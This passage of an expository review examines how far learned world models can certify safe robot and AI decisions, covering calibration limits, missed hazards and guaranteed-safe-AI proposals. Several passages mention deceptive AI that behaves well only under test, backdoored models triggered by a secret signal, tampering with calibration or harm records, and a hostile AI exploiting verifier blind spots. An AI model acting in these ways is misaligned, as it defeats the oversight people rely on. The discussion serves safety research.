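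*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* tests a related certificate on video models. The certificate multiplies the model's error by a measure of how poorly the training data cover the two choices being compared. Suppose 1% of the data show the shortcut and the rest show the corridor. The multiplier is then about 10 for comparing a planner that always takes the shortcut with one that always takes the corridor. It would be 2.3 if the shortcut made up 25% of the data.

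In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, decisions that passed had an average *regret* (the loss compared with the best available action) of 0.06, against 0.38 for those that failed. The visual quality of the generated videos didn't show which decisions were good. When no version of the model passes, the method calculates which actions need more recordings and how many. With 10,000 recordings, five actions and a weight limit of 20, each action needs at least 100 recordings. An action with only 20 needs 80 more, and extra imagined runs can't replace them.

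### Measuring which margins deserve trust

A proof may be unnecessary where a mistake only weakens a training signal. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to solve tasks in text-based environments. The policy proposes four actions, a world model predicts what each would lead to, and a value network estimates each action's chance of eventual success. Training then favours the action with the highest estimate. The *margin* is the difference between the two highest estimates.

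To find out which margins to trust, they return to a state the agent has already visited, try a different action there and play both versions to the end. They sort the comparisons into three groups by margin and compute the average real gain from following the model's preference,

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (G_i^{\text{preferred}} - G_i^{\text{other}}),$$

where $G$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A group with a higher $g$ gets more weight in training, up to a limit. The weights use outcomes from the preceding four rounds, so they change as the policy and the models do.

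In the last quarter of training on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, the preferred action was right in 84% of large-margin comparisons whose outcomes differed. For medium and small margins, it was right in 58% and 55%, close to chance. Much of the accuracy came from comparisons where the world model predicted that one action would end the episode. Late in training, 95% of those were right, compared with only 62% when the episode continued under both actions.

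Setting the weights from real outcomes led to a final success rate of 54.9%, compared with 44.0% when trusting all margins fully and 48.6% when using only the large ones. Each figure comes from a single training run. Gao and colleagues can measure the margins this way because their environments are deterministic and they can recreate any earlier state. A warehouse robot could not easily do the same.

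Their gate and the one by Zhu and colleagues are both used to judge comparisons, but they offer different assurances. An 84% success rate on past comparisons with large margins doesn't bound the error of the next comparison. That rate is enough for training, because a wrong preference has many later chances to be corrected, but a robot about to enter the shortcut doesn't have those chances.

### The case for a general score

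A decision certificate compares a new plan with a reference plan. If the reference plan causes a collision in 20% of runs, a plan that causes one in 15% can be certified. The certificate would be correct, but it would not mean that the new plan is safe. The certified improvement is also in average reward, so individual runs may be worse. A score for the model's error at each state can support an absolute claim, such as a limit on the probability of collision, without a reference plan.

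A general score is also easier to reuse. Delgrange wants one world model to serve many tasks, and the people who calibrate it can't list every decision it will be used for. Each new kind of task changes the population of requests, so the gate needs new calibration cases. A verifier also needs error bounds for every state a controller might reach, before anyone has proposed an alternative.

Zhu and colleagues' own results support part of this argument. The full audit scores the model by its largest transition error, and that score covers any number of decisions. In another of their theorems, an error bound for each state and action determines, at every step, whether the agent may depart from its reference policy. If the bounds hold everywhere, the resulting policy is at least as good as the reference on average, even though the agent keeps replanning. Such bounds can therefore be used both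 to score the model and to test each decision, but a certificate for one decision can't be converted into a score for the model.

The objection to scoring the whole model is that a bound for every state requires accuracy in places no sensible plan would visit. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proposes a compromise. It argues that no agent can know every part of a large environment, so engineers should identify which transitions a given set of goals requires and certify the model only for those. For delivery robots, these might be movements through corridors, junctions and loading docks. Such a certificate could serve many plans and references, as long as they stay within the certified parts.

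## What can a good score fail to notice?

Even a well-chosen certificate depends on whether its score can detect harmful errors. A hazard can go undetected if the encoder discards it, if it is too rare to appear in testing, or if the definition of "unsafe" omits it. This can happen even when the calibration data match operating conditions exactly and every prediction set has its promised coverage.

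### A perfect score for an empty code

In the extreme case of the collapse that affected VAE-MDP, an encoder gives every state the same code $c$. A model that always predicts $c$ is then never wrong. In the notation of the local losses,

$$\phi P(c \mid s,a) = 1 = \widehat{P}(c \mid c,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a, \qquad\text{so } L_P = 0.$$

*SJEPA* (2026) states as a proposition that, without a constraint on the representation, a constant encoder is an optimal solution to the training problem. Gelada and colleagues observed this in practice when their latent states collapsed to zero as they minimised the transition loss.

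This model would get a perfect score on any measure based on latent error alone. Its held-out errors are all zero, so conformal prediction gives a margin of zero with 100% coverage, and the trust horizon is unlimited. WAE-MDP avoids this extreme case because it copies the safety labels into the latent code.

An engineer can easily detect total collapse because the codes don't vary, but may find it harder to notice when an encoder represents the shelves and omits the forklift. The size of the latent error doesn't help, because it depends on the encoder's scale. Dividing every latent coordinate by 100 makes the error 100 times smaller without improving the model.

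### What keeps information in the code

Reward prediction penalizes giving every state the same code, because states with different rewards need different codes. Gelada and colleagues describe the reward and transition losses as conflicting, and early in training the transition loss dominated. Reward prediction also preserves only information that affects the reward. A delivery robot's battery temperature, for example, has no effect on its rewards until the battery catches fire. Predicting safety labels helps only with hazards that someone has labelled.

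Reconstructing the image forces the code to describe the whole scene, but large objects dominate the loss. In a 64 × 64 pixel image, a 4 × 4 pixel object covers 0.4% of the area. The error signal from small objects is too weak to train the encoder to perceive them, a problem *Dreaming* (2020) calls "object vanishing". *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a possible recent case, in which NVIDIA's Cosmos model stopped reconstructing a ball that was still visible. The paper suggests that the ball's small size was the cause but calls this speculative.

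Joint-embedding models predict codes instead of images, so they need another way to prevent collapse. Many add a loss term that makes the codes vary, for instance by pushing their overall distribution towards a Gaussian. SLS² uses such a term. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AVL-JEPA* that these terms constrain the distribution of codes regardless of the actions that produced them. An encoder can satisfy them by recording differences in wallpaper and lighting, even if it doesn't record the physical effect of an action.

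Qiao and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task called TwoRoom. They measured whether actions with very different physical results also had very different predicted codes. For a published model with a Gaussian term, the rank correlation was 0.35. It rose to 0.53 when they also trained the model to infer the action from the change in code and to make similar predictions from clean and noisy images. In a block-pushing task with noisy images, the same changes raised the success rate from 15.3% to 81.5%.

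By contrast, *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) reports a proof by other researchers that prediction with a Gaussian term recovers the world's underlying variables up to a linear map. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a linear map can shrink an important variable until it hardly affects the distance between codes, which planners and error bounds often rely on. No training term can recover a variable if the observations contain no information about it.

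Inferring the action can also replace the Gaussian term. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) explains that a constant encoder could identify the action no better than chance, so the encoder has to keep whatever distinguishes the effects of actions. It may still leave out a forklift that moves the same way whatever the robot does. *CF-JEPA* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that signals outside the agent's control can crowd out useful information. Both concerns are reasonable, but controllability alone doesn't determine whether a moving object is irrelevant or dangerous.

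Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* for organising the latent space around physical quantities. A verifier could then check a statement about speed or distance directly. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that structured models predict selected physical variables. If nobody selects temperature, the model will have no variable for it.

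### A full bottle that looks empty

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give a real example in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* A robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether one is coming. In 50 trials with full bottles, a camera-only world model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake once.

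Such a hazard could pass a formal check. Suppose 2% of the bottles in a kitchen are full, and an engineer records the worst latent error in each of 99 random tilts. For 95% coverage, the margin is the 95th smallest of these errors. About two of the tilts spill, and their errors are the largest, so the margin comes from an empty bottle and is narrow. No spill lies within this margin of the predicted states, so the planner certifies the tilt at 95%. The certificate is correct because 98% of tilts are harmless, even though every full bottle spills.

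Separate calibration solved the same problem for the shortcut because the robot could detect when it was about to enter the shortcut. The camera-only model gives full and empty bottles the same code, so any wider margin for the full ones must also apply to the empty ones.

Kim and colleagues calibrated a camera-only model and one with touch on 50 spills, aiming to let through at most 12%. The camera-only model then had to reject any movement with a predicted spill chance above 2%, while the model with touch could allow up to 24%. With either model, the robot spilled in 14% of new trials with full bottles. With empty bottles, it completed the pouring movement in 60% of trials with touch but only 18% without it.

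In another experiment, the robot had to keep a pan of wax from overheating on a hotplate. A simple classifier that read the camera model's code was 87% accurate at detecting whether the wax was too hot. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was only 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With an infrared camera, balanced accuracy was 98%. This test can show that an encoder fails to capture temperature, but only if someone already suspects that temperature matters and can measure it.

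The camera-only safety filter left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. Kim and colleagues then trained a model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. Its internal representation contained no more information about overheating than before, but its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had apparently learned that lifting helps, but it still couldn't detect when lifting was necessary, and the filter intervened at widely varying temperatures.

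### What a clean record proves

Twenty successes in 20 trials sound conclusive, but Kim and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate that starts at 80%. The calculation for a clean record is short. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

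$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs, all without failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

The bound for 20 runs is one-sided, so it is a little lower than Kim and colleagues' interval implies. Nath and colleagues tested SLS² in 35 runs per task, so its 100% safety on Rope is compatible with a true failure rate of one in twelve.

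If a delivery takes five minutes, one robot would need about 28 years of continuous work to complete three million deliveries. A hundred robots could do it in three and a half months, but any update to the policy during that time would restart the count. One failure would raise the number of deliveries needed to about 4.7 million.

Even with conformal prediction, a finite interval with a miss rate of one in a million needs 999,999 held-out cases. Those cases must also represent the conditions in which the model will be used. Wang and colleagues note that a finite test without collisions doesn't show that the model represents every relevant hazard.

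### Simulating disasters

A world model can generate dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality. Suppose a forklift emerges from a blind spot in one crossing out of 10,000, and the robot then hits it 1% of the time. The overall collision rate is one in a million, so an engineer who simulates ordinary crossings needs about 100 million of them to see 100 collisions. If the forklift emerges in every simulated crossing, 10,000 are enough. The engineer then multiplies the resulting collision rate by 1/10,000 to get the overall rate.

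This is *importance sampling*. In general, one draws $N$ situations $x_i$ from a distribution $Q$ in which disasters are common, and weights each failure by how much rarer the situation is under the real distribution $P$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

The method requires fewer simulations, but both factors in the forklift example still need real-world evidence. The 1/10,000 must come from observed traffic, and the 1% depends on how accurately the model predicts braking. If the real robot collides in 5% of these encounters, the estimate is five times too low, however many simulations the engineer runs.

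If the model's transition error is at most 1% per step, its predicted chance of a collision over ten steps may be off by up to 10 percentage points. The true chance in a forklift encounter could then be 11%, and these encounters would contribute 11 in a million instead of one. That would still be a useful limit. But with the same error in the other 9,999 crossings, their true collision rate could be as high as 10% even if the model predicts no collisions.

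*Stress testing* searches the world model for the conditions that lead to the worst outcome. If it finds a collision, engineers can check whether it also happens on a test track, so even an inaccurate model can be useful. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, because the model may be unable to produce a collision that could really happen. According to Wang and colleagues, a model's value as an evaluator depends on whether it is independent enough of the system it tests and covers the relevant conditions. A policy trained inside the same model could share all its mistakes.

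A forklift that passes behind a shelf is a difficult case for current video models. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2's original predictor, which doesn't take actions as input. For one version of the model, the prediction matched a scene with the ball in 92% of cases immediately after the ball disappeared, and in none 0.27 seconds later. A simple classifier could detect the ball from the encoder's output every time, so the encoder didn't cause the failure. When most of the surrounding image was also hidden, the same version kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds. If a model loses track of hidden objects, a stress test run inside it would seldom include a forklift coming out from behind a shelf.

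Xie and Alanwar mostly fixed a related failure, involving balls hidden in boxes, by training the predictor for 3,000 steps on simulated containers. This also raised the model's score on a standard test of intuitive physics from 84.2% to 93.3%. But training without containers raised the score too, so the benchmark didn't show whether these models remembered hidden objects.

### Plausible images, wrong physics

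Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a world model's success in one respect predicts its success in another. Their benchmark, *WMEval*, runs the same actions in an interactive world model and in the Unity game engine, then compares the results. It covers nine scenes and six models, and most tests use five generated runs.

A model could follow a command and still get the consequences wrong. In a scene with a rolling ball, the models Project Genie and LingBot-World moved almost exactly in the commanded direction, scoring 0.98 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their relative motion errors compared with Unity were 0.77 and 0.49.

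Errors also appeared when events had to follow one another. In another scene, a ball rolls, hits a beam, topples it and sets off a chain of dominoes. Questions about single stages were answered correctly 90% of the time for Project Genie's videos and 100% of the time for Unity's. If each of the four stages were right 90% of the time independently, about ten of 15 Project Genie videos would show the whole chain correctly, but only three did. The same automatic judge accepted 13 of 15 Unity videos, so its mistakes explain little of the difference.

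Other results were similar:

- In a billiards scene, two models placed the ball within a metre of its correct final position on average, but their errors in momentum and energy were 23% and 27%. Unity's own videos, measured in the same way, gave 4.9%.
- The model Waypoint-1.5 drew the smoothest and most stable shadows of all six. The sun directions implied by the shadows of different objects disagreed by 98 degrees, the largest disagreement in the test. For the other five models it was between 59 and 77 degrees.

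Unity is itself a simulation, and software had to estimate the physical quantities from the generated videos, but the gaps are large compared with the errors measured on Unity's own videos. *LabWorld* (2026) found a conflict between appearance and physics when reconstructing pipette movements from laboratory video. Removing the constraints based on physical events improved the overlap with the image from 0.508 to 0.572, but reduced the number of physical constraints satisfied from 35 out of 35 to 5.

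### Errors in the safety label

A proof that a robot avoids "unsafe" states needs a way to recognise them. In SLS², a classifier does this, outside the scope of Theorem 1, and a rule written by people supplies the classifier's training labels. For a plan of $T$ steps, adding up the possible failures gives

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \delta + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \beta_k + \rho.$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance of leaving the tube, $\beta_k$ is the chance that the state at step $k$ breaks the rule although the classifier accepted it, and $\rho$ is the chance of a harm that the rule doesn't count. With $\delta = 5\%$, ten steps at $\beta_k = 0.5\%$ and $\rho = 1\%$, the guarantee for a plan certified at 95% is only that it will be harmless with probability at least 89%.

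Calibrating the classifier does not directly give $\beta_k$. Nath and colleagues calibrate on held-out violations, which limits the share of violations that the classifier accepts. The planner needs the share of accepted states that are violations, which also depends on how many of the states it considers are violations. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of violations and 90% of safe states. If half of the states the planner considers are violations, 10% of the accepted states will be violations. If 90% are violations, that share rises to 50%.

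| Violations among the states considered | Violations among accepted states | Sum over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 27% |
| 50% | 10% | 100% |

A planner that looks for short routes past obstacles will consider many states close to a violation. It may also favour states that the classifier wrongly accepts, because choosing the best-looking of many plans tends to select one that looks better than it is.

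The labeling rule can also be wrong. In the Rope task, Nath and colleagues label a state by the approximate height of the rope's lowest point, which they estimate from how much a simulated rope sags. Kim and colleagues count wax as overheated when the *average* brightness of its infrared image passes a threshold, so a small hot spot might not count. They also count a spill only if more than five grains of rice fall.

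These are sensible rules for an experiment, but calibration can't reveal their errors because it uses the same labels. Suppose a rule overlooks 5% of real violations, and the classifier accepts all of these and 2% of the rest. The measured miss rate is 2%, while the true one is

$$0.05 \times 100\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 6.9\%.$$

Finding the difference requires comparing the labels with actual harm. To show that a rule misses fewer than 1% of violations, the clean-record formula requires about 300 real violations, all of which the rule must label correctly.

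Wang and colleagues distinguish risks that are underestimated from risks that the safety rule omits. Better predictions can correct an underestimate, but not an omission. If the rule covers only collisions, even a perfect world model would predict no violation when a robot drops its load or presses too hard against a person.

### When someone chooses the errors

The failures described so far are accidental, but Wang and colleagues also review deliberate attacks, which can target a model's training data, sensor inputs, memory or records of past outcomes. These attacks limit what calibration can establish, because calibration assumes that future errors resemble past ones, and an attacker can choose cases where they don't.

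Some tampering has a limited effect. If an attacker secretly replaces five of 99 calibration errors with zeros, the 90th smallest error in the altered set is still at least as large as the 85th smallest in the original, so the nominal 90% coverage guarantee falls only to 85%. An engineer who can limit the number of altered records can therefore allow for them in advance.

Someone can alter a model to behave normally until a particular signal appears. If the test data doesn't contain that signal, the model's calibration can be excellent, and even three million clean runs are no evidence of how it will behave once the attacker sends it. Wang and colleagues stress that resistance to random faults isn't evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts to the defence.

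Rejecting all unusual data is risky because real but rare hazards also look unusual. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping physically plausible hazards and isolating data with an unverifiable source or timing. They also recommend safeguards that rely on partly independent sensors and models. An emergency brake that uses the same camera as the world model can fail at the same time as the model.

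## Could such scores support safety claims about advanced AI?

Most of the systems in the previous sections are robots, simulated vehicles or small control tasks. *Guaranteed safe AI*, the programme to which Delgrange links his proposal, seeks similar guarantees for AI systems in general, including ones more intelligent than people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in such systems. Testers may miss a serious failure, and a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only during it. They want developers to be required to demonstrate that a system is safe if it poses more than some level of risk, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants are.

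### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system combines an AI with three other components. The *world model* describes the possible effects of the AI's actions, the *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and the *verifier* computes how well the AI meets the specification in the world model. Formally, the world model assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification gives every policy a score between 0 and 1 in that model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier returns a range for the score. If the required probability is 99.9%, the lower end of the range must be at least 99.9%, so a range from 99% to 100% is not good enough.

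These sets of distributions work like those in a robust Markov decision process, so a reliability score that held at every state could supply them.

The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to *overapproximate* them. An overapproximation allows everything that could happen, and possibly more. Suppose a worker stands 5 metres in front of a robot that needs one second and 2 metres to stop. If the worker can move at most 2 metres in that second, the two stay at least 1 metre apart, whichever way the worker goes. The proof depends on that 2-metre limit being right, because a worker who runs 4 metres in that second could hit the robot.

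Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if someone built them successfully.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-made, after a full audit by human experts |
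| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

DreamerV3, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 are at level 1. Calibrating them would not raise their level, because the scale depends on the kind of model and who has checked it. But a black-box simulator with a valid error bound at every state would fit the formal definition, and it could support a stronger guarantee than an audited causal model whose error nobody has measured. The methods in the earlier sections don't yet provide such a bound, because conformal coverage and local losses are averages, and the published bounds for WAE-MDP were vacuous.

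A language model could produce a more readable world model by writing it as a program. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model writes such a program from a few observations, a model checker looks for violations of the specification, and the language model revises the program. The checker compares the program only with the specification, so observations are still needed to test whether the program matches the environment.

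For an imperfect model, Dalrymple and colleagues give a short calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The product is valid if the limit $\varepsilon$ holds regardless of what happened at earlier steps. With a 1% error rate per step, the guarantee after 100 steps is 37%. A 99.9% guarantee over a million steps requires an error rate of at most one in a billion per step. Confirming that rate through observation alone would take about three billion predictions without an error, by the formula for clean records.

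### Keeping many world models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single model and its error bound with many candidate models, called theories. It compares them to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right about the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the danger is always at least as high as the right member's. The method ignores pessimistic theories that the data have made implausible.

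Each theory $i$ starts with a prior probability $P(i)$. After observing the data $D$, its posterior probability $P(i \mid D)$ is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under that theory. Let $h_i(x)$ be the probability of harm in situation $x$ under theory $i$, and let $i^*$ be the true theory.

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior probability of the true theory $i^*$ almost surely approaches 1. A guardrail can then use the estimate $h_j(x)$ from the theory $j$ with the largest product $P(j \mid D)\,h_j(x)$. Once the true theory is the most probable one, $P(j \mid D)$ is at most $P(i^* \mid D)$, so $j$ can have the largest product only if its estimate is at least the true theory's estimate, $h_{i^*}(x)$. The theorem shows that the true theory will almost surely become the most probable one, but does not provide a way to tell when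 it has.

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so Bengio and colleagues prove another result that doesn't assume independence. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps those whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of the theory itself and all those ranked above it. Call the remaining set $I_\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and in all situations,

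$$h_{i^*}(x) \le \max_{i \in I_\alpha} h_i(x).$$

The proof uses the fact that $1/P(i^* \mid D)$ does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If it never does, the posterior of the true theory stays above $\alpha$, so the theory remains in the set.

Suppose there are three theories about forklifts in the warehouse shortcut, which started out equally likely.

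| Forklifts in the shortcut | Posterior | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 90% | 0.1% |
| Occasional | 9% | 5% |
| Frequent | 1% | 30% |

The average chance of a collision, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.84%. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/3 \approx 0.017$. At $\alpha = 0.015$, the set contains the first two theories, and the bound is 5%. If these had been three of a thousand equally likely theories, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00005, so "Frequent" would stay in the set and the bound would be at least 30%.

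As in Young's example, more trips through the corridor would not help, so the agent could not take the shortcut until it found evidence about it. But an agent that encounters many such disagreements may be unable to do anything useful.

The theorem assumes a countable set of theories that includes the true one and gives it a prior above zero. If the real danger in the shortcut is a loose shelf that no theory includes, the maximum is the highest of three wrong estimates. More data may not correct this, because in the independent case the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth on average, and these may still be wrong about harm.

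Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions up to 25 times. A reward above a threshold caused an "explosion" that killed the agent and ended the episode. There were 1,024 theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. A large $\alpha$ also usually led to an underestimate of the risk when an action's true risk was 50%. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail performed about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

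Even this small experiment shows that the guarantee can require a lot of caution. A realistic version would have far more theories, and nobody could compute their posteriors exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks, which brings back the problem of unreliable uncertainty estimates. They leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit them.

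### Is the world too complicated to model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that there is nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the comments that known physics covers all ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Another commenter answered that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure, because scientists rely on experiments to choose their approximations.

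Both may be right. A correct theory isn't a usable world model if nobody can compute with it. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that physical laws alone don't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence is below a set limit. This would require a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that a proposal of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest the much easier task of building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. It could check each sequence against a list, but it would not protect against new pathogens.

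Proponents of formal guarantees have three general replies to the objection. A guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty, so that it weakens where the model is poor. An AI could carry out a complex, dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough for accurate models to exist. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

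The reply about uncertainty is correct, but a guarantee that properly allows for uncertainty may be vacuous. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's predictive knowledge may also be in a form that people can't inspect.

Explicit assumptions are useful in practice because a monitor can check them during operation. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend switching to a trusted backup controller when observations contradict the model, and limiting how long the AI may run before the next verification. These measures help only if the first sign of error comes early enough to prevent harm, and a forklift already in the robot's path would be too late.

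### Who can define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a causal definition of harm: an action is harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 0.8 to a worker on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot turns left and bruises the worker, which lowers the value to 0.6. Turning right would have left it at 0.8. Turning left was harmful if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. Someone has to choose the default for every situation, and Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

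Indirect effects are harder still. A programmer commenting on Dickson's essay thought it realistic to prove that a program behaves as intended, but the same program might send a series of harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Ruling this out would require describing everything that could go wrong in other people's systems.

*Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities based on a conference with participants from 11 countries, adds that people can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It also calls disagreement about how AI should behave fundamentally unsolvable, although societies have accepted ways of managing it, such as voting.

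Proponents answer that other approaches to safety need specifications too, and that AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications differ. This is partly convincing. Testers also need a standard, but they can recognise a harm in an outcome even if nobody had listed it, whereas people writing a proof have to define the harm in advance.

Bengio and colleagues would treat different interpretations of harm as different theories and use the most cautious plausible one. This avoids committing to a single interpretation, but it can still fail if the labels are faulty. For example, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm agree as long as the records are accurate, so the data cannot favour either. If someone tampers with the records, the new data will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues note that a sufficiently inclusive set of theories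 would keep both until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering itself as harm, the AI can try to avoid the first instance of tampering.

### People and other AI systems react

A world model for advanced AI usually has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check them all. The earlier example modelled the worker this way, which works for movement because people can run only so fast. No such limit applies to what someone may do after reading a chatbot's answer. The verifier will have to reject almost every answer if the model allows every reaction, and if the model allows only some, the guarantee depends on people keeping to them.

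People may also change their behaviour because of the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers could become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would undermine a safety record from a million earlier miles. Song and colleagues point out that a car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. In both cases, the errors used to calibrate the model would no longer represent its future errors.

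In principle, guaranteed safe AI handles a hostile AI better than testing does. The verifier checks what the AI proposes to do, so the AI's motives don't matter and nobody has to understand its inner workings. But this works only if the world model is reliable for every action the AI might propose, including actions the AI chooses because the model is wrong about them.

### Would only narrow systems qualify?

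When a commenter asked whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like system would always act safely, Omohundro said his aim was more limited. He wants to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, using software without security holes and hardware that provably limits how much computing power an AI can use. The commenter replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this issue is "potentially huge". His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on one proven infrastructure, and getting them all onto it is a political problem that proofs can't solve.

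*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. According to the talk, developers who relied on such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, describes a way to prove properties of learned systems. An automated method extracted the algorithm that a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. The speaker calls this a toy example but thinks it supports a law banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. However, addition has an exact definition and requires no model of the world, so the example does not address the hardest part of the problem.

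Dalrymple and colleagues argue that partial successes, such as secure software, reliable sensors and remote off-switches, would be valuable even if the most ambitious plans failed. Narrow guarantees like these could reduce the damage an AI can do, but they wouldn't show that the AI itself is safe.

### What current methods can assure

Song and colleagues state that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. Formal verification gives certainty under its stated assumptions, and they think it could help check AI-written code and the software that contains an AI. They list world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but say these are hard to build. Their assessment carries extra weight because Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who helped plan the document, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

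Safeguarded AI, the largest practical test of the idea, has since changed direction. It is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build support for releasing powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees.

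By November 2025, frontier models had improved faster than the programme's designers expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled its plan to train specialised AI for the work because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme put more money into tools for modelling and proof instead.

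In 2026 the programme also dropped its planned second phase of applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

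Eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. An earlier American programme offers a good precedent. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Physical applications are at an earlier stage. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with companies to test applications.

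ARIA said it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change doesn't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. As a result of the change, however, the programme will produce less evidence about such guarantees. Software is well suited to proof because the rules of a programming language are known exactly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) describes formal methods as proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification". For a robot, such a proof also depends on a model of the floors, forklifts and people around it.

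### When proofs become cheap

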